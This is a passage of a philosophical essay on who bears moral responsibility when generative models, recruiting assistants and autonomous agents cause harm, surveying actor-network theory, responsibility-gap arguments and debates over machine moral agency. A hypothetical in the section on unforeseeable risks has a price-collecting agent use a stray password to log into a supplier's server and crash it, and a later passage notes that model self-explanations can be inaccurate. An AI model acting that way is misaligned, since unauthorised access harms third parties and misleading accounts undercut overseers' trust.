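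The best-known attack on generalised symmetry is *Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992), by the British sociologists of science Harry Collins and Steven Yearley. The title refers to the game of standing in the road until a car gets dangerously close. They thought their colleagues were competing in a similar way to abandon the most certainties. Their main objection was that Callon had no method of his own for finding out what the scallops did. If he had investigated them himself, he would only have been an amateur biologist, so he had to rely on the marine biologists, which gave scientists back the authority that sociologists had set out to examine.

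Callon and Latour replied in the same volume with *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (Latour and Callon, 1992). By their account, their critics accused them of bringing back naturalism, the idea that nature determines what people believe, and technical determinism, the idea that machines determine how people live. They answered that the problem came from Collins and Yearley's own assumption that every explanation must draw on either nature or society, so that any credit given to a scallop was taken from people. Callon and Latour wanted to study how people come to draw the line between nature and society.

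That dispute was about sociological method, and one could take either side without changing one's view of who is to blame for harm. But the question of evidence also applies to generative models. Like the electricity company in the Ivory Coast, a model's developer often holds the records that outsiders depend on. The marine biologists had no obvious reason to misreport the scallops, whereas a developer facing a complaint has a strong incentive to say that nobody could have expected the model's behavior, and describing models as acting makes that easier to say. Collins and Yearley's question, how do you know what the thing did, is therefore worth asking the developer.

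Bloor raised a different objection in *Anti-Latour* (1999), denying that his original rule had left out objects. In the early twentieth century, the physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft disagreed about whether electric charge comes in a smallest unit. Bloor argued that only something that differs can explain a difference. Both men were dealing with the same electrons, so the electrons, though real, cannot explain why they disagreed. In *For Bloor and Beyond* (1998), Latour acknowledged his debt to Bloor but said he could not keep Bloor's sociology intact, because its definition of the social world was impossible. He joked that objects' only role in Bloor's scheme was to prove that Bloor was not an idealist, someone who thinks that reality depends on minds.

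Bloor's argument helps with example A, though he was not writing about blame either. Suppose that thousands of people use the photo-editing app and very few make sexual fakes of their colleagues. They all have the same model, so the model doesn't explain why this user did it and the others did not. Suppose also that a rival app, built on the same model, has a filter that would have stopped the reworded request. Then the difference between the two apps lies in what their makers did. Each comparison identifies someone who ought to answer, and an investigator needs to make both. A list of everything that contributed to the picture would include the user, the model and the missing filter, but would not show which made the difference.

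### What it means to say that things have agency

Edwin Sayes's *Actor–Network Theory and methodology* (2014) distinguishes four senses in which actor-network theorists say that things have agency. David Banks summarizes them in a review on The Society Pages, a sociology website. Things make social relations last, as a worn hiking trail guides walkers without a park official to lead them. They act as mediators, changing what people do rather than merely standing in for someone. They belong to moral and political associations, because more than logic, norms and the threat of punishment shapes people's choices. They also bring together actors from different times and places. Banks's example is the New York planner Robert Moses, whose construction projects still obstruct commuters decades later.

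Sayes says explicitly that none of this gives things morals or a will of their own. The "minimal conception of agency" that remains covers anything that makes a difference to something else. *Actor-network theory and ethnography*, a guide for researchers in medical education, gives the example of a thermometer, which doesn't act on its own or decide that a patient has a fever, but does help to establish that there is one. A generative model certainly has agency in this sense, but so does a thermometer, and having it doesn't show whether the model could deserve blame or be a moral agent in a stronger sense.

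People who write about AI often have that stronger sense in mind. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle criticise the hype about models that act with "increasing agency" and dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. Their point applies to the recruiter's shortlist, because saying only that "the agent decided" would leave out the developer, the software firm and the recruiter.

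Sayes himself raises the objection that bears most directly on responsibility. Replying to Banks, he quotes an aside from his own paper saying that actor-network theory makes it impossible to ask "which individuals and groups should be held accountable". Latour (2014), in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT*, nonetheless calls Sayes's paper "very balanced and extremely interesting", though that hardly commits him to every remark in it.

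Banks thinks the fault is more basic. He cites the philosopher Sandra Harding, who argues that actor-network theory cannot locate structures of domination, and the anthropologist Kim Fortun, who asked in 2013 whether Latour's approach could cope with the American Chemistry Council. The council had advertised chemicals as essential to life while poor families were living in homes made of plastics that could give them cancer. Banks complains that the theory offers "intentional ambiguity" just when people need specifics. *What has become of critique* similarly charges that actor-network theorists have given up criticism for value-neutral description. Martin Crowley's *Accidental Agents* describes a wider stand-off over the same issue, between writers who think effective politics depends on a uniquely human will and those who spread agency across groups of people and things.

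Sayes's word "impossible" is too strong. Callon asks observers not to judge while they describe, but they or a court can still use the description to judge afterwards. Fortun's example is harder to answer, because an organisation with something to hide can influence the description itself. A software firm that does not want to know whether its recruiting assistant is biased can choose not to test it. A symmetrical account of example B would then record the scores, the instructions and the recruiter, but might never mention the test, because a test that nobody ran leaves nothing to trace. The investigator would need some prior idea of what the firm ought to have done to notice that the test was missing.

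## Why might nobody be responsible for what a learning machine does?

A software firm that sells a recruiting assistant without testing it for bias has failed to take a precaution it could have taken. But philosophers of technology have argued since 2004 that there may be nobody to blame if a maker tests its machine thoroughly and warns its customers, but the machine still harms someone. They call this a responsibility gap, and argue that machines that learn will make such gaps more common.

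### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), who starts with ordinary machines. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Everyone knows roughly what a candle should do, but more complicated devices come with an operating manual, which puts operators in control by telling them what to expect.

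His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. That includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. The operator therefore answers for harm from a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for harm from one that doesn't.
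3. Some machines learn during use, by changing the rules they follow. Nobody can specify in advance what such a machine will do in every situation.
4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or prevent some of what the machine does.
5. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

Matthias adds that society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

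One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars. At first a technician steers it from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself. It photographs each stretch of ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge the ground ahead. It also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on records it made after landing.

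The vehicle is lost in both versions, which is a problem for Matthias. If the first loss is just an accident, it is not obvious why the second is a responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes the two by defining a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility our theories let us assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. Someone who loses their home in a storm may want a person to blame, but on reflection nobody thinks there must be one. By that test, the lost vehicle is probably an accident in both versions.

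Matthias's lift is a better candidate. The lifts in a tall office building learn from the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should start waiting there, then stop when it ends. They learn by trial and error, so Matthias regards some mistakes as unavoidable. He then supposes that a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum overall, but it could not have predicted this wait.

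In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. The difference may not matter to the executive, who lost money because of the lift and can complain to the manufacturer about the decision to sell it, even if nobody controlled that particular wait.

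Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together. His first premise is much less plausible for the law, which sometimes imposes liability without fault, so his argument, if it works, shows a gap in blame.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Königs quotes at length in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), applied the argument to weapons in 2007. If a weapon that chooses its own targets kills civilians and nobody can be responsible for the deaths, Sparrow argues, there is nobody to prosecute for war crimes, and armies will fight with less restraint. He also argues that, whatever the consequences, armies owe their enemies someone who can answer for the decision to kill them, and that an army that fails to provide one treats them "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

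Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as by building a monument to the people its weapons killed. He adds that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. That second point is somewhat persuasive, but a bereaved family can't learn from a monument why the weapon fired on their house, and they could reasonably expect the army to explain.

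In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher described a retribution gap, in which people want to see someone punished for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. According to Königs, Danaher feared that this gap would undermine trust in the legal system. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites his warning that people may look for a scapegoat.

The wish to punish, however, is a poor guide to whether anyone has a grievance. In example B, a recruiting assistant gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. The applicants may never learn that a model scored them, and so may not wish to punish anyone, but they have still lost their interviews. Königs therefore leaves this wish out of his definition. For him, a gap exists when nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does and the system's autonomy is the reason.

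Most writers on the subject assume that responsibility gaps are bad. Danaher came to disagree in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Some choices will harm somebody whatever one does. As Da Silva explains Danaher's view, it can be better to delegate such a choice to a machine, which feels no anguish, even if nobody is then responsible for the outcome. But delegation probably does not remove responsibility so completely. If a hospital used a machine to decide which of two patients gets the last bed, somebody would have had to choose what counts in a patient's favour, and the other patient's family could ask about that choice.

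### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias saw only one of at least four gaps. They also point out that long before machines could learn, there could be nobody to blame for what a company or bureaucracy did, because so many people contributed to it. Of their four terms, "culpability" is blameworthiness, the two kinds of "accountability" are forms of answerability, and "active responsibility" is forward-looking responsibility. The table applies the four terms to example B and to example A, where a user got a photo-editing app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague.

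| Gap | What is missing | Does it arise in example A? | Does it arise in example B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No. The user knew what the picture was. | Possibly, if nobody could have been expected to find the pattern. |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | In part. The app company may not know why the reworded request got past its filter. | Yes. The recruiter cannot explain a score to an applicant. |
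| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | No. No public body took part. | Only if the employer is a public body. |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | Probably, if the app company thought only about its users. | Probably, if each firm left the testing to another. |

For moral accountability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and cannot give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. For public accountability, they cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not say why systems that allocated welfare benefits in some US states had failed. Their example of the active responsibility gap is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that the company's products benefit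 the public and that limiting their harm to people's privacy or well-being is somebody else's job.

Da Silva objects that calling all these problems responsibility gaps is confusing, because they have different causes and remedies. A rule that requires companies to explain their systems might help with public accountability and still leave nobody to blame. The manager's case supports his objection, because someone who doesn't realise that they have a duty still has it, and we can often blame them for neglecting it. If the software firm in example B never thought that checking for bias was its job, there is a gap in active responsibility, but there may be no gap in culpability, because the firm may be to blame for that neglect. The list still helps us work out what the applicants lack, since they might get an explanation without anyone to blame, or the other way round.

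### Fixed models and open-ended inputs

Most generative models do not fit Matthias's third premise. Once training ends, their internal connections stay the same until the next version. When a chatbot seems to get to know its user, the product is often only storing notes from earlier conversations and adding them to the next prompt. The models are unpredictable mainly because people can type anything, and partly because most products choose among likely outputs at random.

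Matthias says that once a neural network has finished training, engineers cannot read off what it has learned, but they can try inputs and observe the outputs. If the network keeps learning, even these tests will not fully reveal what it contains, because the contents keep changing. So by his account, the developer of a fixed model has a kind of control that the lift's manufacturer lacked. The developer can test the same version that customers will use and, after a complaint, rerun the same prompt a hundred times.

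Nobody can test every prompt, but other people control some of what the developer does not. Matthias writes that the programmer of a learning machine hands over part of the control to its surroundings. In example A, the image model's surroundings included a user who kept rewording a request until it worked, and that user is plainly to blame. Example B has no such person, because the recruiter only pasted in ordinary applications.

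The software firm in Example B could have found the bias before it sold the product, which also counts against a gap. Matthias considers whether a manufacturer could answer for its lifts statistically, for instance by showing that 97 per cent of them run close to their best. He rejects this because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. It can't guarantee that a particular passenger won't wait too long, but bias is a statistical pattern, so the firm could have tested for it by comparing many scores. A single low score proves very little, since the applicant might have deserved it.

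Agents are closer to the machines Matthias had in mind. He observed that an agent acts where its maker cannot see it, so the maker may learn of a fault too late to intervene. Even if the model inside an agent is fixed, the web pages it reads and the replies it receives vary, and any of them can affect what the agent does next.

### Broken promises and undeserved credit

Matthias's examples are machines that move or classify things, whereas many generative models hold conversations. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that conversation creates a separate responsibility gap. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday and it is closed, you owe that friend in particular an apology. A chatbot produces sentences that look like statements and promises, and Löhr thinks we have no other words for them. But a chatbot does not seem to be the kind of thing that can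 owe anyone an apology.

Several philosophers reply that the chatbot speaks on behalf of the people or company behind it. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant, Alexa, and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in your home. You tell it to turn on the oven at six and come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because Amazon warned you in the manual to expect mistakes while the assistant learned. Löhr concludes that no human owes you an answer for what it said. He thinks we must either widen our notion of responsibility to cover such chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they do not really speak.

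The oven example is weaker than it looks because it depends on an assistant that learns after the sale, which most chatbots do not. Even if the assistant did, Amazon would have decided to let it control an oven while it was still learning, and could have made it check whether the oven was on. We also say that a clock tells the time, without thinking that a slow clock owes us anything. Still, Löhr is right that a false statement wrongs the person who relied on it, and a company that apologises to the public may not have apologised to that person. But the gap he describes does not cover people who never talked to the model, such as the colleague in example A.

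Relying on a model may also reduce the credit people deserve for good results without reducing the blame they deserve for bad ones. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), start from a traditional view that negligence can be enough to deserve blame for a bad outcome, while credit for a good one requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves little credit, even if the paper is excellent. Someone who publishes generated text full of careless errors can deserve blame for them, even though they hardly worked on it.

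The user in example A might offer the excuse that the app did nearly everything, but this counts against it. Making the picture took very little skill, but blame does not require skill. A recruiter who interviews the best candidate because of a score deserves little praise for spotting talent, but could still be at fault for trusting scores that nobody had checked. That would be negligent only if the recruiter had some reason to check them, so we can't conclude from the asymmetry alone that someone is to blame in example B.

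Danaher, one of the paper's many authors, took a stricter position in 2016. Königs reports that Danaher did not think negligence alone was enough for retributive blame. The two positions are compatible if a careless person can deserve criticism without deserving to suffer. Together, though, they mean that a harm could leave a retribution gap even when someone is plainly at fault.

### Denying the gap

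Some apparent responsibility gaps are only failures to find the responsible person. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of stepping in chewing gum when the person who dropped it, and is to blame, is long gone. Rejected applicants who cannot find out which firm supplied a model are in a similar position. Their problem is serious, and a company can make it worse by keeping its records secret, but being unable to identify the firm does not show that nobody is responsible.

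Königs goes further and asks when a true gap could ever occur. He imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer could not have controlled or precisely predicted what the vehicle did, but is obviously to blame for taking so little care. An engineer who sent it out intending to hurt people would also be to blame. So if there are gaps, they arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to name conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system causes the damage but would be blameworthy if a conventional machine had caused it.

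A maker is blameless after taking every reasonable precaution and blameworthy if careless, whether or not the machine is autonomous. Autonomy does not seem to provide a new excuse, but it may make an old one, "I could not have known", true more often. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the culpability gap in roughly this way, so Königs's challenge is less damaging to their version than to Matthias's.

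Königs also thinks that gaps, if they exist, are little to worry about. We can still blame makers who are careless, so people need not fear that gaps will encourage carelessness.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, makes two replies. The first is that a gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition, so nobody could coherently say that one had occurred but was not a problem. This is mostly a dispute about words. Königs says in a footnote that he would deny that gaps exist if they had to be problematic by definition.

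Königs wants engineers to foresee and limit the harm. Champagne's second and more substantial reply is that nobody can do that for a machine that truly makes its own decisions, any more than parents can for their adult children. By "truly", he means with an autonomy like free will, and he writes that nobody has yet built such a robot. So this argument has little bearing on the recruiting assistant or the photo-editing app. Champagne also accepts that we can demand answers from the people who release a truly autonomous machine, which is much of what the executive waiting for the lift would want.

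Lauwaert and Oimann dispute the premise about control, arguing that people can be responsible for harm they could not control when it happened. Suppose a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the steering at that moment, but is still responsible because they knew the risk and chose to take it. Lauwaert and Oimann say the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it could kill a civilian, but not whether, where or when it will.

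The comparison is persuasive about control. The driver in Duff's example, whose fit nobody could have foreseen, had just as little control but did nothing that needs excusing, so the difference between the two drivers must be what each of them knew.

But Lauwaert and Oimann overstate their case when they add that people who take a risk are responsible for whatever comes of it. Everyone who drives knows that they might hit a child. If a careful driver does so because the child ran out from behind a van, we may expect the driver to explain what happened, but we would not usually blame them. Blame requires that the risk was unreasonable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller put forward a similar view in 2016, arguing that when a bridge collapses although the engineers took every reasonable precaution, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what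 is in dispute, since nobody has settled what reasonable precautions for AI would be.

Lauwaert and Oimann also regard the user as the most obvious culprit. This view fits a commander, who knows what weapons do, better than a recruiter, who may know much less about the scores than the firm that sold them. They doubt that a responsibility gap would make it much harder to prevent harm, because a programmer can correct an algorithm that ignores women's cover letters without anyone being punished. That correction may protect later applicants, but it doesn't help the women whose letters the algorithm has already ignored.

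Daniel Tigard makes the most sweeping denial of the responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Danaher sums up the reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to some human, there is no gap, and if we cannot, it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible.

The second half of the dilemma is open to doubt. Da Silva cites a test by Johannes Himmelreich in which we ask whether a human who had done what the machine did would be responsible for it. A recruiter who knowingly marked applicants down because of their names certainly would be, so the applicants' demand for someone to blame looks more reasonable than a complaint about the weather. Königs objects that the answer depends on which human we imagine. A recruiter with an unconscious bias, in a firm that had never heard of unconscious bias, might have an excuse. The test can show that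 the demand is understandable, but perhaps not that it is justified.

Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* is more constructive, describing holding people responsible as a way of understanding them and improving how they act in future. *Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with him that people routinely hold one another responsible despite lapses of knowledge and control, but objects that he does not explain what justifies the practice. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, it answers that being held responsible helps people become more responsible. For example, blaming a software firm for not running a test it hadn't thought of may well lead it to run the test next time. But this benefit does not settle whether the firm deserved the blame the first time, which matters to anyone worried about responsibility gaps.

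*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". There is a good case for treating knowledge and control separately, since the epileptic driver shows that a person can lose control and still be to blame. It is harder to justify blaming someone who lacked knowledge, and even Lauwaert and Oimann concede that there may be a gap if the consequences were unforeseeable.

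### Unforeseen details and unforeseeable risks

So whether a maker is responsible depends largely on what the maker must be able to foresee. Suppose a shop has an agent collect its suppliers' prices. One supplier's website limits how many pages a visitor can open. The agent finds a password left in a public file, logs in to the supplier's server and copies so much data that the server crashes. The supplier's customers cannot place orders for a day. Nobody told the agent to log in, and neither the developer nor the shop expected it to.

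Whether anyone could have foreseen a harm depends on how narrowly it is described. Nobody could have foreseen this particular password or crash, but that isn't enough for a responsibility gap. If it were, there would be gaps everywhere, because the epileptic driver could not have foreseen this particular cyclist either. But it is also too easy to say that the developer knew "something might go wrong", since everybody could foresee a harm described that broadly. A company that wants to avoid blame will describe the harm narrowly, and its critics will describe it broadly.

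One way to choose a description of the danger is to ask what precaution a developer could have based on it. A developer who expected agents to use any password they found could have blocked them from logging in anywhere without permission, which would have protected the supplier. But nobody can guard against one particular password in one particular file, and "something might go wrong" is too vague to act on. The developer is therefore at risk of blame if it knew, or should have known, of the danger under a description specific enough to show what precaution to take.

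How much blame the developer deserves then depends on what it knew and what precautions it took. If the agent had used stray passwords during testing and the developer released it without a safeguard or a warning, the developer was reckless. If the developer never tested the agent on websites that restrict access, it was probably negligent, because an agent that collects prices will obviously meet such websites. The shop may share the fault if it ignored a warning. But if the developer tested the agent on many restricted websites, and nobody had ever seen an agent use stray passwords, there may be nobody to blame. That would be a true responsibility gap, at least if we think the supplier can reasonably demand someone to blame, as it could not if the weather had caused the harm.

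A gap of this kind is unlikely to last, because once the incident becomes known, the next developer can no longer say that nobody could have expected it. Biased hiring software, as in Example B, is already familiar enough for Lauwaert and Oimann to use it as a stock example. A firm that sells a scoring tool can therefore hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable, even if it did not know which names would get low scores. The firm could still escape blame by showing that it had tested carefully and that the pattern was too faint for the tests to detect.

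The supplier whose server crashed might have to accept that nobody was to blame, but the developer would still owe it an explanation of what the agent did and what would stop the agent from doing the same again.

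## Can the model itself bear part of the responsibility?

If neither the developer nor the shop is to blame for the supplier's server crash, the supplier might want to blame the agent that logged in with a stray password.

The agent certainly helped cause the crash, which would not have happened without its login. To bear part of the moral responsibility as well, it would have to deserve some of the blame, or at least owe the supplier an explanation of its reasons.

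People who call a model a social actor may mean only that it bears the causal share of responsibility. Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo (2024), in *Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems*, argue that people used to interact through technologies and now interact with them. But by "agency" they mean only the ability to change the relations between other actors, which requires neither consciousness nor intention. They take this meaning from actor-network theory, whose symmetry principle lets a sociologist attribute the same kind of agency to a thermometer.

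The model's causal share in a harm does not reduce anyone else's moral responsibility for it either. If a woman sets fire to a barn, the dry hay inside helps cause the fire, but she is no less to blame. Likewise, the user in example A deserves as much blame for the fake nude picture of a colleague as if they had made it by hand.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that some software is a moral agent even though it has no mind. Their argument relies on levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Suppose a collector, a mechanic and an insurer discuss the same car. The collector considers its alarm and previous owners, the mechanic its engine and paint, and the insurer its market value and the price of spare parts. None of them is wrong, but each can draw only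 the conclusions supported by the features they consider.

At a given level of abstraction, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

One of their examples is Menace, a device made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position in the game, and a bead drawn at random from the box decides the next move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that stood for Menace's moves, and after a win adds more of them, until Menace stops losing. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees Menace change how it plays, so at that level it is an agent, but it isn't one at the level of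 someone who also looks inside the boxes and sees only a fixed procedure for moving beads.

The same is true of most current chatbots, which seem to learn from a user's corrections although the model inside stays fixed.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, one human and one artificial. One kills a patient and the other cures her, and an observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell which is the human. Both are "accountable", meaning that each is the source of something good or evil. To be responsible, and so to deserve praise or blame, an agent also needs the right mental states. A search-and-rescue dog can be accountable for saving a life, although it thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he did not know who the man was.

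They also propose that people judge software by a threshold. An email filter might count as good if it misdirects no more than a certain percentage of messages. A threshold could also work for the recruiting assistant in example B, which gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. The software firm could measure the score gap between equally qualified applicants and set a limit on it. But someone has to choose the limit, and the applicants could ask that person to justify it.

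The word "accountable" is misleading here. We usually call people accountable if others can demand an explanation from them, but Floridi and Sanders require only that the agent helped cause a morally good or bad outcome.

Their choice of level is also open to objection. They think it appropriate to ignore the code when users cannot see it, as with most commercial software. A firm could then turn its product into a moral agent just by keeping the code secret. They do accept that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, and a level that leaves out the developer is a bad choice for finding out who should answer for a crashed server.

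### Intentions borrowed from makers and users

The philosopher Deborah Johnson makes a similar objection. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), rejects any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. She starts from a standard account of action, which has five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
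2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

A computer can meet all of these except the first. To explain why intention matters, Johnson imagines that John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something terrible. Both want to stop her and both see a gun, but only John shoots. In her view, John formed an intention that Jack did not, and he was free not to form it. Some computers behave unpredictably, but she says we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters.

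If we can't tell whether a machine has the relevant kind of freedom, we can't rule out that some future machine will have it. So Johnson's conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents doesn't follow.

Johnson's account of where a machine's aims come from is more persuasive, and it does not depend on freedom. When a landmine kills a child many years after a war, nobody intended that death, but the mine exploded because a designer built it to explode under pressure and soldiers put it in the field. Johnson says that designer, user and device acted together. She then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but she thinks this shows only that they are taking a risk.

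*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, discusses whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Johnson argues that it could not, because even a program that learns does so in the way someone programmed it to.

But this doesn't make the designer blameworthy for everything the program does. Johnson also says we do not hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee. The developer of the shop's agent could therefore have helped cause the server crash without being to blame for it. Denying that the agent is a moral agent does not close the responsibility gap unless some human meets the conditions for blame.

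### Combinations of people and technologies

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher influenced by Latour, thinks it is a mistake to look for intentions only in people. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek (2008) describes how ultrasound scans change the way expectant parents see a fetus. At 11 weeks it is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it can look as big as a newborn baby, and it seems to float free of its mother's body. The parents begin to see it as a separate person, and also as a possible patient, because the thickness of its neck fold indicates the risk of Down's syndrome.

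To be certain, the mother would need a further test, which Verbeek says causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Parents who came for a first look at their child may therefore have to decide whether to take that risk, and later perhaps whether to end the pregnancy. Because scans are now routine, refusing one is also a decision.

Verbeek concludes that moral intentions belong to combinations of people and technologies, and that we should give up the idea of a human "prime mover" behind every action. He acknowledges that this makes responsibility hard to attribute. He is answering Aaron Smith, who argued that there is always such a person, even if a complicated situation hides them. Verbeek replies that this view fails to take the moral importance of technology seriously.

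Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) point out in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* that Verbeek attributes moral agency to the combination of people and things, but still recognises differences between its human and non-human parts.

The ultrasound example shows that a technology can change which decisions people face and what they consider when making them. The recruiting assistant probably does this too. A recruiter who sees a column of scores may start thinking about where to set the cutoff instead of whether the applicants could do the job. But we can still ask the recruiter why they trusted the scores and the software firm why it showed a single number, while we cannot question the combination of recruiter and assistant. Verbeek's approach therefore gives us more to ask the people about, but it does not make the assistant partly answerable.

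### Moral factors

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, tries to recognise the influence of things without calling them moral agents. He reserves that term for beings that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that are responsible for what they do. If we also call a speed bump a moral agent, he argues, we lose sight of what is special about people. A car may slow down because engineers intended the bump to slow it, but the bump has no intentions of its own. We can also reason with a person, but we can only rebuild or remove a bump.

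Brey instead uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or a person's moral behaviour. A factor is positive if it helps uphold some moral principle and negative if it works against it. It is intentional if somebody meant it to contribute in that way, and otherwise accidental. The app's filter in example A was an intentional positive factor, though it failed. The image model was an intentional negative factor, because the user meant it to produce the picture. In example B, the recruiting assistant was an accidental negative factor. None of these factors bears any responsibility, but people can be responsible for them.

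This is the clearest vocabulary of the four, because we can use it to say that a model made a large difference without suggesting that anyone should blame the model. One of Brey's contrasts fits less well now. People can reason with a language model, and it will often change its answer, but the change usually lasts only for that conversation. The developer still has to retrain the model, or the deployer to rewrite its instructions, before it responds differently to the next user. Brey foresaw software that could deliberate about right and wrong, and suggested calling it "quasi-moral" because it would still lack free will and the capacity to feel blame.

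These philosophers disagree largely about the word "agent". Even Floridi and Sanders, who apply it most broadly, do not think it makes sense to blame software.

### Reasons, sanctions and compensation

We expect people who answer for a harm to give their reasons, accept a sanction if they were at fault, and pay any compensation they owe the victim. We can ask whether a current model could do any of this.

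A model can certainly produce an explanation for its output, but the explanation may not be accurate. If a recruiter asks an assistant why an applicant got a low score, it may mention a gap in their employment, which might have little to do with how it arrived at the score. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and measured the effect on what the models reported about themselves. The models showed some ability to report on their internal states, but it was highly unreliable. In other studies, models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that tendency when asked.

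A more accurate report would help an investigator, as a flight recorder does, but giving a reason involves more than reporting a cause. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for having too little experience commits herself to treating similar applicants similarly, and they can complain if she doesn't. Fenoglio argues that a model's reports about itself are not commitments of this kind. The assistant is not bound by its explanation for one applicant when it scores the next.

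The reasons would also have to be the model's own. Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that machines are excused because their designers determine in advance the beliefs and desires behind their choices. This is too simple for the recruiting assistant, because nobody chose the pattern it learned about names.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) offers a better argument that a language model is not an autonomous agent, partly because it is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own norms or goals. The paper relies on theories that tie the mind to a body, which not everyone accepts, but its point about goals fits the server crash. The agent had a reason of a kind to log in, because doing so helped it collect prices, but the goal of collecting them was the shop's.

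Employees also pursue goals that someone else has set. But an employee has agreed to this, and may refuse to break into a server because she thinks it is wrong. A model may refuse too, but mostly because its developer trained it to, and the developer could train it to comply instead. Parents also influence what their children will refuse to do, but they can't change it at will once the children have grown up.

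Whether a model can be punished depends on what punishment is for. Brey describes one view on which people deserve blame and punishment, and another on which these encourage better behaviour. Véliz, in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be accountable mainly because they are not sentient. If so, a model could hardly deserve punishment, since nothing done to it would be bad for it. Floridi and Sanders suggest that people could modify, isolate or delete harmful software, but they compare this to raising a river's banks after a flood, which is not a punishment.

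On the second view, the threat of having to withdraw the recruiting assistant gives the software firm a reason to test it, because the firm, as developer, decides whether to replace a model that caused harm and bears the cost. This holds even though the model itself may seem an ideal target, since developers already train models by penalising bad outputs. A prompt that threatens deletion might change the assistant's output too, as many prompts would, but that does not show that the assistant has anything to lose.

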